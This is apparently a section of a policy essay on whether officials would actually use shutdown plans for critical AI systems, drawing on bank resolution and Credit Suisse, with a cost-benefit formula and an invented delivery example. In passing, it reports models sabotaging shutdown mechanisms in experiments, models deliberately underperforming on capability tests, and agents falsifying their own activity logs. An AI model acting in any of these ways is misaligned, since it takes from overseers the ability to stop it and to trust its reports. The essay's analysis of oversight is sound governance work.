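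On 27 February 2026, during a dispute over military uses of Claude, President Trump announced on social media that federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Anthropic could have cut off access in an evening, but the administration evidently thought that the agencies most dependent on Claude would need half a year to replace it. A federal judge in California blocked the order in March.

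## Whether a shutdown plan for a critical AI system would be used

None of the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 is reported to have suddenly removed an AI system that essential services needed. Customers had used Claude Fable 5 for only three days, and the developers' own pauses mostly delayed future models. Any forecast for a critical system therefore has to rely on reasoning and on comparisons with other industries, and several authors have chosen banking for the comparison.

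### Published comparisons with banks

Most of these comparisons are about a developer that runs out of money. Frazier, in *We may face another 'too big to fail' scenario*, argues that the collapse of companies such as OpenAI and Nvidia would be unacceptable because large businesses rely on their products. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, adds that developers have a strategic interest in looking indispensable. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), investors will expect a rescue if a disaster is large enough to force an emergency response and the industry seems critical to the economy or national security. A government that cannot credibly refuse to rescue a developer may also find it hard to switch off that developer's main product.

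New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* proposes in detail how to resolve AI companies. A public receiver, modelled on the American deposit insurer, would take over an insolvent developer, remove its managers and keep its services running. The receiver could forbid the company to delete its models and could override contractual "kill switches". The proposal is close to bank resolution but nearly the opposite of a shutdown plan, because it is designed to keep the AI systems running.

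In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) looks for AI equivalents of six parts of the international rules for banks. He proposes "AI retirement and emergency shutdown plans" as the equivalent of banks' resolution plans, commonly called living wills. These should reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis. He would also apply stricter rules to a "Systemically Important AI Institution". But the shutdown plans get only one row in a table, and his system covers models that developers use internally, whose withdrawal would hurt few outsiders.

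*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) concludes from Credit Suisse that an authority must use its powers and not merely hold them, since FINMA had broad powers but "never pulled the top rung". This reading makes the failure look like FINMA's alone, although FINMA had an order ready to sign and depended on others for the money. Zhang (2026) observes something similar in the United States. After 2008, Congress required living wills and created a special procedure for liquidating large financial institutions, yet in the panic of March 2023 "nobody seemed to bother" with either.

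None of these works calculates when the benefits of a shutdown outweigh the harms, or compares a shutdown in detail with the Swiss decision of 19 March 2023. The formula, the invented example and most of the comparison below are inferences that go beyond this literature, and nobody has tested them against experience with a critical AI system.

### Why officials might leave the plan unused

Switching off a critical system causes visible harm within hours. Clinics cancel appointments, payments arrive late, and the official who gave the order is held responsible. The order may have prevented something worse, but nobody can prove that once the system is off. An official who waits will usually avoid blame, because most warnings are not followed by serious harm.

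*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how dependence adds to this pressure. An organisation may have the legal authority and physical means to stop a system but still find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative.

Officials can also nearly always try something milder first. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend one pattern of use, or shut the whole system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) calls the bill the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. An official with these options will be tempted to suspend one pattern of use and see what happens. That may be the right decision, but it can also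 become a way to avoid ever ordering a full shutdown. In March 2023, the UBS takeover similarly allowed Swiss ministers to avoid using the resolution plan for Credit Suisse.

People sometimes fail to stop something even when the way to do it is easy and obvious. Perez recounts the case of a man who died ten days after an escalator accident at a Massachusetts station in February 2026. He fell, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button, which anyone may use without permission.

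Perez also used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. This is weaker evidence of reluctance than it seems, because where a stop would have been possible, the obstacle was usually a lack of legal authority or technical capacity. Officials were not passing over a prepared plan. Because the database records harm, it may also miss cases in which someone stopped a system before it caused any.

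### Why they might use it

A bail-in is final because no court can undo it, whereas an AI system that has been shut down can return the next day with its customers' data intact. Officials can therefore order a short stop to gain time for an investigation, and if the stop proves to be a mistake, the result is a few days of lost service. They can limit the stop to one function, one country or one group of users, and lift it in stages, as the US government did with Anthropic's two models. Users may have another system to turn to during the stop.

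The developers' own pauses show that companies will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety, but delaying a future model is weak evidence about whether a developer would cut off a hospital's access to a model it already uses.

Two US government orders are more informative. The order on Fable 5, which users had barely begun to rely on, took effect at once, but the government gave its own Defense Department six months to stop using Claude. The motives differed, but the government moved more slowly when its own operations depended on the model. If that pattern is general, the amount of dependence on a system will matter more than the quality of its shutdown plan.

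### When stopping is worth the cost

A simple formula shows why. Stopping a system is worthwhile when

p × L > C × (1 − f)

Here p is the chance that the system causes serious harm if it stays on, and L is the size of that harm. C is the harm an outage would cause if users had no fallback, and f is the share of the system's work that the fallback can do. The left side is the expected harm from leaving the system on, and the right side is the harm from turning it off.

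Suppose an AI system plans deliveries of food and medicine across a country. Its developer finds a flaw that would let an attacker take control, and fixing it requires turning the system off for a week. Engineers put the chance of an attack during that week at 2% and the damage at €10 billion, so the expected harm is €200 million. The table shows the same flaw appearing at four different times.

| When the flaw appears | C, € million | f | Cost of stopping, € million | Expected harm, € million | Better choice |
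|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: few firms use the system | 300 | 80% | 60 | 200 | Stop |
| Year 3: most firms use it but still employ human planners | 2,000 | 80% | 400 | 200 | Keep running |
| Year 5: the planners have left | 2,000 | 30% | 1,400 | 200 | Keep running |
| Year 6: firms have a tested second system | 2,000 | 95% | 100 | 200 | Stop |

The flaw is equally dangerous each time, and the officials' courage and plan could be the same too. By year 3 the system does so much work that stopping it costs more than the expected harm. By year 5 the firms have also lost the people who could do the work without it. A second system makes stopping worthwhile again only if it can take over more than 90% of the work. At 85%, stopping would still cost €300 million.

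Fallback capacity also changes how much evidence officials need to justify stopping the system. In year 5, stopping makes sense only if the chance of an attack is above 14%, which engineers will rarely be able to show within a few hours. In year 6, a chance of just over 1% is enough.

The example keeps L at €10 billion, although an attack on a system that most firms use would probably do more damage. If L grew in proportion to C, the expected harm in years 3 and 5 would be about €1,330 million. Stopping would still be right in year 3, but in year 5 it would be narrowly wrong because of the loss of the planners. Growing use alone would therefore threaten a shutdown plan less than the loss of other ways to do the work would.

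The formula also assumes that stopping the system removes the whole danger. If attackers could do half the damage through other copies of the model, stopping would prevent only €100 million of expected harm, and the two options would be tied in year 6.

It also leaves out partial measures. Suppose the developer could block one function at a cost of €20 million and halve the risk. The total expected cost would be €120 million, which in year 5 is lower than the cost of either leaving the system alone or shutting it down. If officials chose this option, it would not show that they had lost their nerve. In year 6, however, a full stop costs only €100 million, so it is better than the partial measure.

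A single figure for f does not show which work remains undone, such as whether the last 5% of deliveries are newspapers or insulin. The figure may also be too high if every firm counts on moving to the same rival, which could not serve them all at once. An abrupt stop can itself be dangerous. Perez gives the example of chemical plants, where a sudden shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so operators must shut them down in a fixed sequence. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

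The numbers are the weakest part of the formula. Nobody can measure a 2% chance of an unprecedented attack, and an average is a poor guide when the harm could be too large for a society to recover from. The formula also adds up losses that fall on different people. A developer loses revenue from a shutdown but may bear only a small part of L, so it can have good reason to keep running a system that the public would be better off without.

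### How far the Swiss case applies

FINMA was ready to carry out a resolution, but the ministers who had to provide guarantees preferred something else. Similarly, engineers may be able to switch off a model when the managers or ministers who have to make the decision are unwilling to do so. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, the ability to switch a system off, from institutional control, the ability to decide to do it. They argue that technical control gives little protection without people who have the authority, information and time to use it. OpenAI's 35-second cut-off for research workloads is an example of technical control. This part of the comparison holds up well because people outside banking also hesitate under pressure.

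Fallback capacity serves the same purpose in an AI shutdown as central bank loans do in a bank resolution, because customers still need a working system or their money the morning after the order is signed. The Swiss government could create its missing liquidity backstop by emergency decree, but a decree cannot produce trained staff, spare computing power or a second system that already has the right data. A lack of preparation would therefore be much harder to make up for in an AI shutdown than it was for Credit Suisse.

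A shutdown plan is easier to use when users can move to a good rival model, whereas UBS's offer to buy Credit Suisse gave the Swiss authorities a reason not to use their plan. But the rival may have the same flaw as the model being shut down. Anthropic found that eight other models could produce the demonstration that had led to Fable 5's suspension, so moving users to one of them would not have removed the risk. Mehta warns more generally that a technique for bypassing one developer's safeguards may work on other developers' similar systems. If it did, officials would have to stop several systems together, leaving users without their fallback.

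Authority is divided differently in the two cases. A Swiss resolution needed several bodies to act together, so the SNB could in effect have vetoed it by refusing to lend. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers without anyone's consent, so a greater danger than a veto is that each party waits for another to act. Perez points out that once customers have connected the model to their own tools and cloud services, stopping it in one place may leave the activity running in another.

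Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much power outsiders should have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares a proposal from each. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails its tests, while OpenAI's would not let the evaluator block a deployment.

Shutdown triggers are likely to cause at least as much trouble as the triggers in the AT1 bonds, where FINMA and the bank disagreed about what the contract meant when it had to be applied. Perez separates two questions that such disputes tend to mix: what evidence is enough to justify a stop, and whose knowledge counts. Anthropic and the US government disagreed on both in June 2026. A bank's capital ratio is an audited figure with an agreed definition, but nobody has an equivalent measure of an AI model's danger, and some models can deliberately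 do badly on capability tests. During the incident at OpenAI in July 2026, agents falsified their own activity logs, according to a UN panel that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Resolution is meant to keep a failing bank's services running. Shutting down an AI system ends its service, so it is more like the bankruptcy that resolution is supposed to avoid. If ministers hesitated to use a procedure designed to keep every branch open, they may hesitate even more to shut down a critical AI system. A closer equivalent of resolution would be to continue users' work with a different model, as happened when Fable 5's requests went to an older one.

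Proposals for handling a developer's insolvency could also conflict with proposals for withdrawing a dangerous model. New Consensus proposes a receiver with a duty to preserve an insolvent developer's models and keep its services running. If one of those models turned out to be dangerous, a safety authority might order its withdrawal at the same time. Lawmakers would have to decide in advance whether the receiver's duty or the safety authority's order takes priority.

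An order to Credit Suisse's holding company would have applied to the whole group, but anyone who obtains an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run a copy. The developer can stop the model on its own servers but not the copies elsewhere. If it has published the weights, Rosenbacke and colleagues note, there is no longer a single company in which a supervisor could sit. Perez wants governments to have emergency powers over the infrastructure on which models run, which would cover some of these copies. A shutdown plan may be of little use for a model that runs on ordinary computers in many countries.

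Rumours also affect banks and AI systems differently. When clients hear that a bank may enter resolution, they withdraw money and make its failure more likely. Firms that hear an AI system may be shut down look for a replacement, which increases f and makes the shutdown less disruptive. Developers and officials therefore have less reason than bankers to keep such preparations secret, unless attackers could learn about a flaw from the warning.

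Finally, an AI system may work against its own shutdown. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. The situations were artificial, and in a test with more realistic situations, resistance to shutdown was among the rarest kinds of misbehaviour. A model can act only through the programs connected to it, so an operator can usually stop it by withdrawing those programs' passwords and permissions. But operators need to keep those controls out of the system's reach.

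### Remedies and their drawbacks

A standing fallback has the strongest claim to priority because it changes whether stopping the system is sensible, while most other remedies only make officials more likely to act. *GPS-Bench* (2026) explains why better paperwork cannot replace it. If a regulator approves the same well-documented supplier for many operators in a sector, each approval can be sound on its own, but a single fault can affect them all, and even perfect documentation does not give them an alternative. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) adds that individual firms cannot see this shared dependence. It points to the United Kingdom's regime for critical third parties, which is aimed at suppliers that many financial firms share.

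The main objection to a second system is its cost. In the delivery example, it reduces the expected loss from the flaw from €200 million to €100 million. If such a flaw appeared once every five years, that reduction would be worth only €20 million a year, probably less than the system would cost. But the second system would also save €1,300 million if the first one broke down by accident for a week. Even one such breakdown in twenty years would add €65 million a year to its value. Firms may therefore be more willing to pay for a second system as protection against ordinary failures. They will still tend to spend too little on it, because much of the benefit of being able to stop a dangerous system goes to other people.

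Drills would show whether the fallback works. An operator would switch the system off for an hour, and later for a day, and measure how much of the work still gets done. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". Mehta also proposes exercises, but they would test how quickly people detect and contain a problem, not how users cope without the system. FINMA's rehearsals likewise did not test whether ministers would choose a bail-in.

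Real outages can hurt people, so hospitals and utilities will want to hold drills at quiet times and with plenty of notice, and the results will then overstate f. Operators could begin with a small part of the system and give less notice as they gain experience, but some services will never be able to rehearse a full outage safely.

Naming a single decision-maker would prevent everyone from waiting for someone else to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish who can stop a system, who can override that person, and who learns of the override. They would eventually add an outside supervisor whom the developer can neither pay nor dismiss. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

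But people who carry personal blame tend to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing very sick patients. A powerful official could also abuse the position, and Mehta warns of retaliation against developers that fall out of political favour. In the Swiss case, FINMA's sole authority was not enough without control of the money. This suggests that a person with the power to stop an AI system would also need some power over the fallback, for instance to make a rival give priority to hospitals.

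Automatic triggers avoid hesitation. Stock exchanges, for example, suspend trading when prices fall by a set amount. But developers will try to stay just below any published threshold, and the threshold may not measure the real danger, as with Credit Suisse's 7% capital trigger. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a rule moves judgement to whoever defines and checks the trigger, rather than removing it. Mehta would combine measures covering recent weeks or quarters, which are harder to manipulate, with tests that can tighten controls immediately.

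False alarms matter most when little fallback is available. In year 5 of the example, an automatic shutdown would cost €1,400 million even if nothing was wrong. Automatic triggers are therefore better suited to brief, cheap stops, such as those under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspicious activity. People should decide on longer withdrawals, and a brief automatic stop gives them time to do so.

Officials will also be more willing to stop a system if they know how it can be restarted. Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other instruments on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. Restart conditions would make a stop look less like an indefinite ban. But a developer will push to meet the conditions as written, even if the original danger has changed.

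The last remedy is a duty to explain a decision not to use the plan. If a warning reaches an agreed level and the responsible person leaves the system running, they would have to record the reasons, the alternatives and the evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a supervisor's decisions not to act be recorded and reviewed in the same way. The Swiss authorities had no such duty in 2023.

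Such a duty could push officials towards stopping too often, because an outage may be easier to justify in writing than a disaster. It could also lead them to write explanations mainly to protect themselves. Reviewers can limit both problems by requiring the record before the outcome is known and by judging whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. Some records would have to stay confidential for a while, since an explanation of why a flawed system is still running would help attackers find the flaw.
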